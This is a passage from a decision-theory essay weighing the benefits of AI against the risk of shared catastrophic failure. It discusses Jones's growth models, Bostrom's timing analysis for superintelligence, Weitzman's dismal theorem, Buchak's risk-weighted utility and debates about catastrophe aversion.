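The rule could have harsh effects after a shared failure. Suppose an AI system serves two groups with equal starting weights. The optimists think the chance of a failure this year is 0.1 percent, and the pessimists think it is 2 percent. A year without a failure barely changes the weights, to about 50.5 percent for the optimists and 49.5 percent for the pessimists. But after a failure, the pessimists' weight is 20 times the optimists'. If the system then had to distribute scarce medical supplies, it would give far more priority to the pessimists, even if everyone had lost the same 150 units. Optimists who had assigned failure zero probability would have no weight from then on.

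Both groups could have agreed to this policy in advance, so the optimists can't complain that the system broke the agreement. They can still object that a mistaken forecast is a poor reason to deny someone medicine. People's beliefs depend partly on their education and on whom they had reason to trust, and some of the people who suffer may be children who never made a forecast. A utilitarian can also object that, in the cake example, the bet yields a total of 30 whatever the colour, whereas splitting the cake yields 40. The bet also fails the no-betting test, because Alice gains only if the chance of a red cake is above two-thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one-third.

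Critch and Russell acknowledge that the policy makes negotiations easier only if the principals will still honour the agreement after one of them has lost the bet. They also assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree, which wouldn't be true of the two auditors before they compared findings.

There is nevertheless a good argument for offering such bets. Critch and Russell worry about countries that can't agree on how to share a powerful AI system and so race to build their own, leaving less time to make them safe. If shifting weights persuaded both countries to share one system, an unequal division afterwards might be much better than the race. This argument depends on the consequences of failing to agree, so it is much weaker for a domestic AI population that a government could regulate without offering anyone a bet.

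Later research has also questioned whether an AI should aggregate preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Critch and Russell for the point that Harsanyi's theorem requires common beliefs, and adds practical, political and philosophical objections to aggregation. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) instead use voting methods to choose an AI system's policy. People in their model can want different things but share one description of how actions lead to results, so the model doesn't cover disagreements about how likely the system is to fail.

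## How much catastrophic risk steady gains can justify

People who agree on every probability and judge by expected welfare can still disagree about how much risk to accept. In the running example, a gain of 1 justifies a failure probability of up to 1 in 150, but only because the loss is set at 150. If the gain is a higher income and the failure kills people, somebody has to decide how much income is worth a given risk to life. Economists and philosophers who have made this judgment for AI have put the highest acceptable risk at levels ranging from close to zero to just under 100 percent.

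### Extra income against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but might wipe out humanity. Let *c* be consumption per person, *u*(*c*) the utility of a year of life at that level, *g* the growth rate and *δ* the yearly chance of extinction. Death has a utility of 0.

One more year of AI costs *δ* × *u*(*c*) in expectation. It adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner should therefore continue as long as

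*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is around $40,000. If *g* is 10 percent and *δ* is 1 percent, the planner keeps going until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

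| *γ* | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is less than 6, so the planner never starts, whatever *γ* is. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Forecasts of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so we can't use the model to decide whether to go ahead.

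It shows that steady growth justifies less risk as people get richer. At today's consumption, 10 percent growth justifies a yearly risk of up to 1.7 percent. Once consumption has doubled, the limit falls to 1.5 percent with log utility and 0.8 percent if *γ* is 2, because people have more to lose and less use for extra money. The running example leaves this out by fixing the gain at 1 unit of welfare. If an AI population raised incomes by the same percentage every year, the tolerable risk would fall while the actual risk rose.

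### Why infinite wealth may not be worth much

If *γ* is 2, the utility function that fits Jones's figures is *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, with today's consumption set at 1. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. A function with a ceiling like this is *bounded* above.

Jones uses this in another version of the model, where the planner decides once whether to adopt AI and the whole risk of extinction comes immediately. If *U*₀ is total expected utility without AI and *U*₁ is the total with AI if humanity survives, adoption is worthwhile as long as (1 − *δ*)*U*₁ is more than *U*₀. The cut-off risk is therefore

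*δ** = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

The cut-off for infinite consumption is only 7 percent because Jones assumes that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. That growth would eventually provide half of the benefit, after discounting. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the cut-off would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, also finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks from AI.

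| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher *γ*.

The last column shows what happens if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Even a planner with a *γ* of 3 would then accept a risk of more than one in four. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but in this model extra years of life don't. Lowering the death rate also brings the same kind of benefit as lowering the risk of extinction, since both make a person more likely to be alive next year.

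So for a cautious planner, the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on a forecast of medical gains. The argument doesn't apply to an AI population whose gains come from office efficiency, and it is weaker if safer, specialized systems could produce the same medical gains.

### Paying to lower the risk

The planner in these models can only take the risk or refuse it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones instead assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks how much to spend on safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

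In the baseline case, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best annual amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. According to Stanford GSB (2026), Jones's modelling supports spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

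The value of a life is the best-supported number in this calculation, and the effect of safety spending is a guess. Still, the calculation shows that a risk can be worth taking and also worth spending a great deal of money to reduce. The same is true on a small scale in year 3 of the running example, where running the AI population without the backup staff passes the expected-welfare test but keeping them is much better.

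### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive, and measures the benefit in years of life. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could develop treatments that keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At roughly 0.07 percent a year, this gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, people's life expectancy rises as long as

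(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if *x* is below about 97 percent.

That figure is the risk at which launching immediately and never launching give the same life expectancy. Like the 1 in 150 in the running example, it is not a recommended level of risk. It also depends heavily on the assumed benefit. It would be 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, and 50 percent if people valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40.

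Bostrom rejects the idea that extra years of life add no value after about age 70. He argues that they seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to relieve. When he tests the assumption that the value of extra years diminishes mildly, the results become only somewhat more cautious.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people continue to die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *r* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls, and *ρ* the rate at which people discount future years. Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

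(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

or immediately, if the risk is already lower. For a starting risk of 50 percent, this gives the following waiting times, with the risk at launch in brackets:

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none (50%) | 29 years (37%) |
| 10% | 9 years (19%) | 11 years (15%) |
| 50% | 3.9 years (3.4%) | 3.9 years (3.2%) |
| 90% | 1.7 years (1.0%) | 1.7 years (1.0%) |

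Waits are longest when safety improves slowly, but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. Discounting matters most when progress is slow, because it shrinks the value of distant centuries. It also lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97 to 44 percent. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

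Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Giving extra weight to the worse off would bring deployment forward, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In year 3 of the running example, the same extra weight counted against the AI population because the worst off were the victims of a failure, who would fall far behind everyone else. In Bostrom's case, the worst off are people who are already dying under present conditions.

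Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

### Consent and future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström accepts that a successful superintelligence could greatly extend lives but considers Bostrom's paper reckless. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this narrow analysis first, since policymakers may take it literally despite its disclaimers.

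One of Häggström's objections is that the model measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants informed consent, at least from a solid majority of the world's population, before anyone builds superintelligence.

People's preferences could change the numbers. On Greaves's reading of Harsanyi, the value of an outcome comes from the risks people would take to get it. Someone who wouldn't accept a 1 percent risk for 1,000 more years doesn't value those years at anything like 25 times the 40 they already expect. A defender of Bostrom can reply that people have hardly thought about this and might answer differently if they were seriously ill. That reply is a reason to ask people carefully, but it doesn't replace their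 consent.

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom leaves out people who haven't been born yet. Suppose that, without superintelligence, future people would live 1,000 times as many years in total as people now alive have left. If superintelligence added nothing to that total, the threshold would fall from 97 to about 3 percent. But if it also made future people's lives 35 times longer, and just as many were born, the threshold would stay at 97 percent.

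Jones finds the same split. If AI brings only infinite consumption, the cut-off falls towards zero as the planner gives more weight to the future, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also halves mortality, reducing the discount rate raises the cut-off to more than 90 percent, even with a *γ* of 3. These high figures require a population that can keep growing as people live longer. On a planet with room for a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived wouldn't rise.

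Counting future generations has a clearer effect on timing. A ten-year delay deprives many people now alive of their chance of a very long life, but barely harms people born centuries later. They benefit from any reduction in extinction risk, so their interests favour waiting as long as safety is still improving. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003, concluding that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

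Governments may not be able to follow this reasoning fully. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which a democratic government can't impose. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's spending model supports this. The best amount to spend in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP when it counts only people now alive, and 29.5 percent when it also counts an equal number of future people.

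### When the expected loss has no finite value

All of these calculations produce a finite average over outcomes. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this average may not exist if nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be.

Weitzman asks how much people would give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the distant future. An extra unit is worth most to people who have almost nothing, so the answer depends on how likely extreme poverty is. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, extreme poverty is so improbable that the answer is finite. In practice, we have to estimate the width from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the curve *fat tails*, meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

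If *γ* is 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. Going from ten such falls to twenty multiplies its value by 10²⁰. With fat tails, the probability might drop only by a factor of about 1,000 over the same range. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite.

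The obvious remedy is to set a floor on consumption, below which everyone is dead. Weitzman bases the floor on how many years of consumption society's survival is worth. If survival is worth 100 years, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption, and if it is worth 1,000, the floor is 0.1 percent. By his *dismal theorem*, the amount people should give up for a guaranteed unit rises without limit as the value of survival does, no matter how much data they have. Any particular floor makes this amount finite, but the amount can depend mostly on where the analyst set the floor.

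In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. One is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Society would then have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit, which no society would do.

The other assumption is that the tails are very fat. Nordhaus compared the largest falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but larger falls became rarer so quickly that the average would be infinite only if *γ* were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. He adds that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would make no difference to the choice.

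I think Nordhaus is right about infinite losses, but his data are weak evidence about AI because most of the countries they cover could trade with others that were still doing well. A failure shared by the whole world would remove that help.

The dispute also reveals a problem with Jones's utility function. When *γ* is 2, utility can't exceed 7 but can fall without limit. Consumption at 1 percent of today's level has a utility of 7 − 100, or −93, far below the 0 assigned to extinction. Jones's model never reaches such poverty because everyone either gets richer or dies. But if a regulator applied the same function to failures that leave survivors, a 1 percent chance of consumption falling to that level would cancel almost the entire benefit of infinite wealth.

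In the running example, the expected loss is finite if welfare cannot fall below 0. But a failure that left everyone at 0 in year 3 would still make the expected balance −0.2 instead of +0.1. So the verdict can depend on how bad the failure is even when the loss can't be infinite.

### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak challenges the use of averages in a different way. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes,

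value = worst outcome + *r*(probability of the better outcome) × improvement

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to improvements that aren't certain. With two outcomes, this gives the gamble the same value as playing it twice and counting only the worse result.

Without the AI population, each person in year 3 is certain to have 200. With it, the worst outcome is 51, and there is a 99.4 percent chance of 150 more:

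51 + 0.994² × 150 ≈ 199.2

The cautious person therefore refuses. Squaring the probability almost doubles the weight of a rare failure, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 0.67 to 0.33 percent, and the AI population passes only in year 1. Year 3's margin is so thin that much milder caution also rejects it, since any power of *p* above about 1.11 is enough.

An evaluator can reach the same verdict within expected utility theory by using the square root of welfare as the utility function. Buchak would say this gives the wrong reason for the verdict, because a unit of welfare is supposed to matter equally at every level. Her theory lets people be cautious without changing the value they assign to each outcome.

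The standard objection is that the theory violates the *sure-thing principle*, which says that a choice shouldn't depend on states in which all the options have the same result. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that regulators will approve a new medicine this year, which would bring everyone to 300 whether or not the AI population runs. The choice then matters only if they reject the medicine, and in that case it is the same as year 3. Yet the cautious person's ranking reverses:

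| | Risk-weighted value with the AI population | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators have rejected the medicine | 199.2 | 200 |
| Regulators have not decided yet | 281.01 | 281.00 |

Before regulators decide on the medicine, the cautious person wants to run the AI population. If regulators reject the medicine, the same person wants to stop the population, even though running it could make a difference only in that case. Hammond's conditions for consistent choice rule out this kind of reversal.

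Buchak replies that applying the sure-thing principle means considering states one at a time, which leaves out features of the whole gamble. The probable medicine makes the whole gamble safer, so a person may reasonably take a small additional risk. This is plausible for someone planning their own life, but harder to accept from a regulator, who would have to tell 1,000 people that the AI population was worth running because of a medicine they might have had.

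## Whether one shared catastrophe is worse than scattered losses

Buchak's cautious person considers only their own gamble, which is the same in both versions of year 3. The expected number of victims is also the same, 6 out of 1,000. But if losses are scattered, the chance of more than 15 victims is about 1 in 2,000, while a shared failure would hit everyone. *Catastrophe aversion* means preferring the scattered losses.

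Rheinberger and Treich (2016) use air travel in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* to show that intuition can favor either spreading a risk or sharing it. The US President and Vice President don't fly together, because one crash could kill both. But suppose a family of four has to choose among four aircraft, one of which has a hidden defect. The economist Thomas Schelling thought in 1968 that they should take the same plane. Each of them has a one-in-four chance of boarding the defective plane however they divide up, but if they fly together, there is little risk that some will be left to mourn the others.

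### Equal risks and large accidents

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for spreading risk equally. Suppose Ann and Bob face independent risks *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a loss, and let *f*(0), *f*(1) and *f*(2) be the social value of nobody, one person or both people losing. The expected social value is

*f*(0) + (*p*₁ + *p*₂) × [*f*(1) − *f*(0)] + *p*₁*p*₂ × [*f*(0) − 2*f*(1) + *f*(2)]

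Shifting some risk from the more exposed person to the other leaves the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ unchanged but raises the product *p*₁*p*₂. For example, if risks of 1.2 percent and zero become 0.6 percent each, the chance that both people lose rises from zero to about 1 in 28,000. An evaluator therefore prefers equal risks only if the last bracket is positive. But the bracket is negative for anyone who would rather have one certain loss than an even chance of two losses or none, because that preference means *f*(1) is more than the average of *f*(0) and *f*(2).

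Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, shows the conflict with cases like these:

| | Nobody loses | One loses | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to lose | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ann and Bob have separate 50% risks | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Ann and Bob share a 50% risk | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Each step down the table moves 50 percentage points from the middle column to the outer ones. An evaluator who averages over outcomes and approves of the first step because it equalizes the risks must also approve of the second. That evaluator therefore prefers the shared risk to Ann's certain loss, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

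Evaluators can escape this if they don't have to obey expected utility theory. Peter Fishburn, in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), worked out which of six conditions for equity between two people are compatible, with and without that theory. To illustrate what giving up the theory allows, suppose a score starts at zero and subtracts the square of the difference between the two people's risks, plus three times the chance that both lose. The separate risks then score −0.75, Ann's certain loss −1 and the shared risk −1.5, so an evaluator using this score likes equal risks and dislikes catastrophes. The score has the same drawback as Diamond's approach, because it also distinguishes between options with equally good outcomes in every state.

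Luc Bovens and Fleurbaey found in *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012) that the ex ante aim of equal chances and the ex post aim of equal outcomes conflict less when the only outcomes are life and death. Keeney's formula helps explain why. If the risks are independent, expected social value depends only on *p*₁ and *p*₂, which are also all that matters to Ann and Bob individually. An evaluator who dislikes unequal outcomes can therefore average over states, respect the ex ante Pareto principle and favour equal risks at the same time. This fails if the risks are correlated, because the chance that both people lose can then change while *p*₁ and *p*₂ stay the same.

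Keeney's conflict also depends on the risks being independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, start with independent risks of 1/2 for one person and 1/4 for the other, so both die with probability 1/8. Giving each person a risk of 3/8 makes the risks equal, and also makes the situation less catastrophic if the two never die together. In year 3, drawing exactly 6 victims by lot would give all 1,000 people the same 0.6 percent risk with no chance of a larger disaster. Operators can get a little closer to this by first sending each update to a few randomly chosen users.

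Usually nobody knows how the risks are linked. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, consider three buildings in an earthquake zone and a planner with enough resources to protect two of them fully. If the planner does so, exactly one building collapses. If the planner divides the resources equally, each building has a one-in-three chance of collapsing. Depending on how those risks are linked, the result could be anything from exactly one collapse every time to a one-in-three chance of losing all three. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in Keeney's setting, making risks more equal always makes the total more uncertain in this sense. Similarly, a regulator who has established that every user faces a 0.6 percent risk still doesn't know which version of year 3 applies.

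### When two kinds of caution cancel out

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, separates two reasons for caution: dislike of inequality between people within a state of the world, and dislike of some states being much worse than others. In his example, three people each have a one-in-three chance of dying from contaminated food. In one case, there is a one-in-three chance that all three die and otherwise nobody does. In another, exactly one person is certain to die. Life counts as 1 and death as 0, and the evaluator expresses caution by averaging the square roots of these values and squaring the result.

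| | Caution about inequality | Caution about bad states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share the risk | 2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Exactly one dies | 4/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 |

Bovens thinks whether it matters more to avoid a catastrophe or to avoid inequality depends on what people could lose. Avoiding a catastrophe may matter more if they could die, and avoiding inequality may matter more if the victims would be left with ruinous medical bills.

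The last column applies both kinds of caution with equal strength, so they cancel out. This is why the concave sum gave both versions of year 3 a score of 14.135. To rank the shared version lower, an evaluator has to be more averse to bad states than to inequality. If they use square roots within each state and logarithms across states, the shared version is as good as everyone having 199.4 for certain, and the scattered version is as good as everyone having 199.8. Rheinberger and Treich point out that when a rule is sensitive to catastrophes in this way, the welfare of unaffected people can change the ranking, which was also a problem for the expected equivalent.

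### What a shared loss destroys

The strongest reasons to fear a shared loss concern its consequences. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson imagines a remote village whose only doctors are Ann and Bob. The death of one would be a tragedy, but if both died, the village would have no doctor and would struggle to attract another.

An AI failure could have similar effects. If 6 people in 1,000 lose their savings or medical care, the other 994 can help them and keep banks and hospitals running. If all 1,000 lose them at once, nobody may have anything to spare, and the institutions that would organize a recovery may collapse. The damage could then last for generations or, in the worst case, lead to human extinction.

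Fleurbaey doesn't deny that such harms matter, but he suspects that catastrophe aversion seems attractive only because people are thinking of harm to later generations, who should already have their own rows in the table. He also argues from symmetry. A one-in-*n* chance that all *n* people gain $10 seems better than a certain gain of $10 for only one of them, because it treats people more equally. By the same reasoning, a one-in-*n* chance that everyone loses $10 should be better than a certain loss of $10 for one person. The same should hold for early death, which he treats as a larger loss.

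The symmetry is doubtful for large losses. Losing $10 hurts about as much whether or not other people lose $10 too, but losing your home is much worse if nobody can take you in. Like Hammond, Fleurbaey can enter the larger loss in the table. Suppose other people can reduce a scattered loss in year 3 from 150 to 120 while losing almost nothing themselves, but the collapse of institutions raises a shared loss to 170. The expected loss per person is 0.72 in the scattered version and 1.02 in the shared one. With a gain of 1, only the scattered version passes, even if the evaluator has no special aversion to catastrophes.

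Losses to future people can make an even bigger difference. If a shared failure also reduced the welfare of 5,000 people not yet born by 10 units each, their expected loss would be 300 units, three times the group's expected gain of 100 in the original example.

Extinction is harder to include because people who never exist have no welfare to count, and Fleurbaey's framework assumes a fixed population. He accepts that it may be reasonable to prefer one certain death to a one-in-*n* chance that all *n* people die, if killing everyone would prevent far more than *n* times as many future lives as killing one person. Even with a better table of prospects, we would need population ethics to decide how much those missing lives matter.

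He also considers "triage" preferences, which aim to limit the number of people who suffer a large loss, even if those people lose more. An evaluator with these preferences might think one painful death less bad than two painless ones. If they value each state at the square root of people's average squared welfare, the scattered version of year 3 is worth 200.4 and the shared version 200.1. But this evaluator would also rather let one person lose 150 than have two people lose 75 each. Anyone who wants to protect the worst off would find that hard to accept, except perhaps in emergencies where sharing the loss would save nobody.

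Once the table includes all the consequences for people, the remaining case for catastrophe aversion rests mainly on things that are valuable apart from anyone's welfare, such as the survival of a culture or of humanity. Harsanyi's individualism gives these no weight of their own. Someone who rejects that individualism can consistently give a shared catastrophe extra weight, but has to explain what was lost besides the welfare of the victims and their descendants.

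### Two ways to lose 97 percent

Bostrom estimates that launching superintelligence could raise life expectancy if the risk that everyone dies is below about 97 percent. His model doesn't distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and the certainty that 97 percent of people die. If survivors live for 1,400 years, people can expect about 42 more years in both cases, compared with 40 without the launch.

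In a 2026 exchange about the paper, a critic argued that nearly everyone would find it horrible to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Gambling with everyone's lives seemed even worse to the critic, because it would probably leave nobody to have children or continue anything people value, so it must be horrible too. To remove other differences between the two cases, the critic suggested choosing the survivors by lot, in groups of family and friends.

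One reply was that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not. Another was that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal lifespans, which matters to many egalitarians.

With square roots, the expected equivalent of the gamble is 42 years, because everyone has the same fate, while that of the lottery is only about 1.3 years. The critic's argument therefore fails against an egalitarian who counts only people now alive, since that person can find the lottery appalling and still consider the gamble slightly better than no launch.

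It is much stronger against someone who also counts future people. Three percent of today's population is more than 200 million people, who could have descendants for a very long time, while the gamble would probably end human history. So the ranking of the two deals depends largely on people missing from Bostrom's table, much as Fleurbaey's diagnosis suggests.

### What people choose in surveys

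Most surveys have found little public support for catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on choices between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, participants preferred the more catastrophic risk. Three showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed. In one study, published in 1995, researchers asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Twenty percent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse.

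Some of these results are more about fairness than about catastrophe. In one study, all but one of 53 participants wanted to give 100 islanders equal doses of a scarce serum rather than give half of them double doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe because equal doses make a very high death toll more likely. But the participants may have just wanted everyone to have the same chance.

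Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked a more informative question, which holds each person's risk fixed, in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982). Participants compared the certain death of one unidentified person out of 100 with an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each of the 100. The independent risks carry a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths, and 100 of the 118 participants preferred the single certain death. But when other researchers later repeated the question, 42 of 53 participants chose the independent risks.

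The wording of the choice can reverse which option most people prefer. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to 400 deaths for certain, and the other carries a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. 78 percent of people chose the gamble when the description mentioned only deaths, but 72 percent chose the certain result when it mentioned only lives saved. In a later study, the description included both deaths and survivors, and 43 percent chose the certain result.

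Catastrophe aversion also varies with the type of hazard and the people asked. One study found it for nuclear accidents. In a study of road accidents, people's choices implied that they considered 1,000 deaths in one accident about as bad as 330 separate deaths. A group of 22 senior French officials was strongly averse to catastrophes, while Swedish officials were evenly divided.

All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Researchers also typically asked participants to ignore wider harms to society. The surveys are therefore evidence against a general dislike of people dying together, but they don't show that people are indifferent to losing their hospitals or their government. Public acceptance of large accidents also doesn't establish that this acceptance is justified. Several studies suggest that people have trouble grasping large death tolls, so 1,000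 deaths may feel much less than ten times as bad as 100.

### Average harm or a separate limit

Someone who accepts Fleurbaey's reply can judge an AI population by expected welfare or the expected equivalent, without a separate limit on shared failure. But the estimate of harm must reflect how many people lose at once. In the example with a scattered loss of 120 and a shared loss of 170, an analyst who multiplied the failure rate by the usual loss from small failures would get an expected loss of 0.72 for both versions. The shared version would seem safe, although its true expected loss is 1.02.

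Someone who is averse to catastrophes in themselves also needs to know how probable a shared failure is. Some European regulators already set a maximum frequency for industrial accidents that kill at least a given number of people. In Rheinberger and Treich's terms, a regulator is neutral about catastrophes if its limit for 100 deaths is a tenth of its limit for 10 deaths, and catastrophe averse if it is a hundredth.

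In the running example, a regulator could require that the chance of more than half the users failing together stay below 0.5 percent a year. The shared version would pass in years 1 and 2 and fail from year 3. The scattered version has the same expected losses but would pass in all ten years, so the regulator would still need the expected-welfare test to stop it after year 3.

Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. A fixed limit of 0.5 percent rules out a risk of 0.51 percent however large the benefits, and allows one of 0.49 percent however terrible the failure. A risk may not be negligible even if its expected death toll is low. A 1 in 10 billion chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of less than one death, but *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that anyone averse to global catastrophes should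 demand a considerably lower risk.

A limit also has to cover the whole AI population. Stefánsson points out that a regulator who ignores the tiny risk from each of many chemicals may ignore a serious combined risk. Similarly, suppose a country depends on ten AI models, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of a disastrous failure. Every model meets a 0.5 percent limit, but the chance that at least one fails is about 1 percent.

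An evaluator with no special aversion to catastrophes still has a practical reason to limit the risk, because nobody knows exactly how large the loss from a shared failure would be. With a gain of 1 per person, a limit of 0.5 percent keeps the expected balance from turning negative if the loss is at most 200 per person. If the loss could be as high as 500, the limit would have to be 0.2 percent, and the AI population's risk already reaches that level in year 1.
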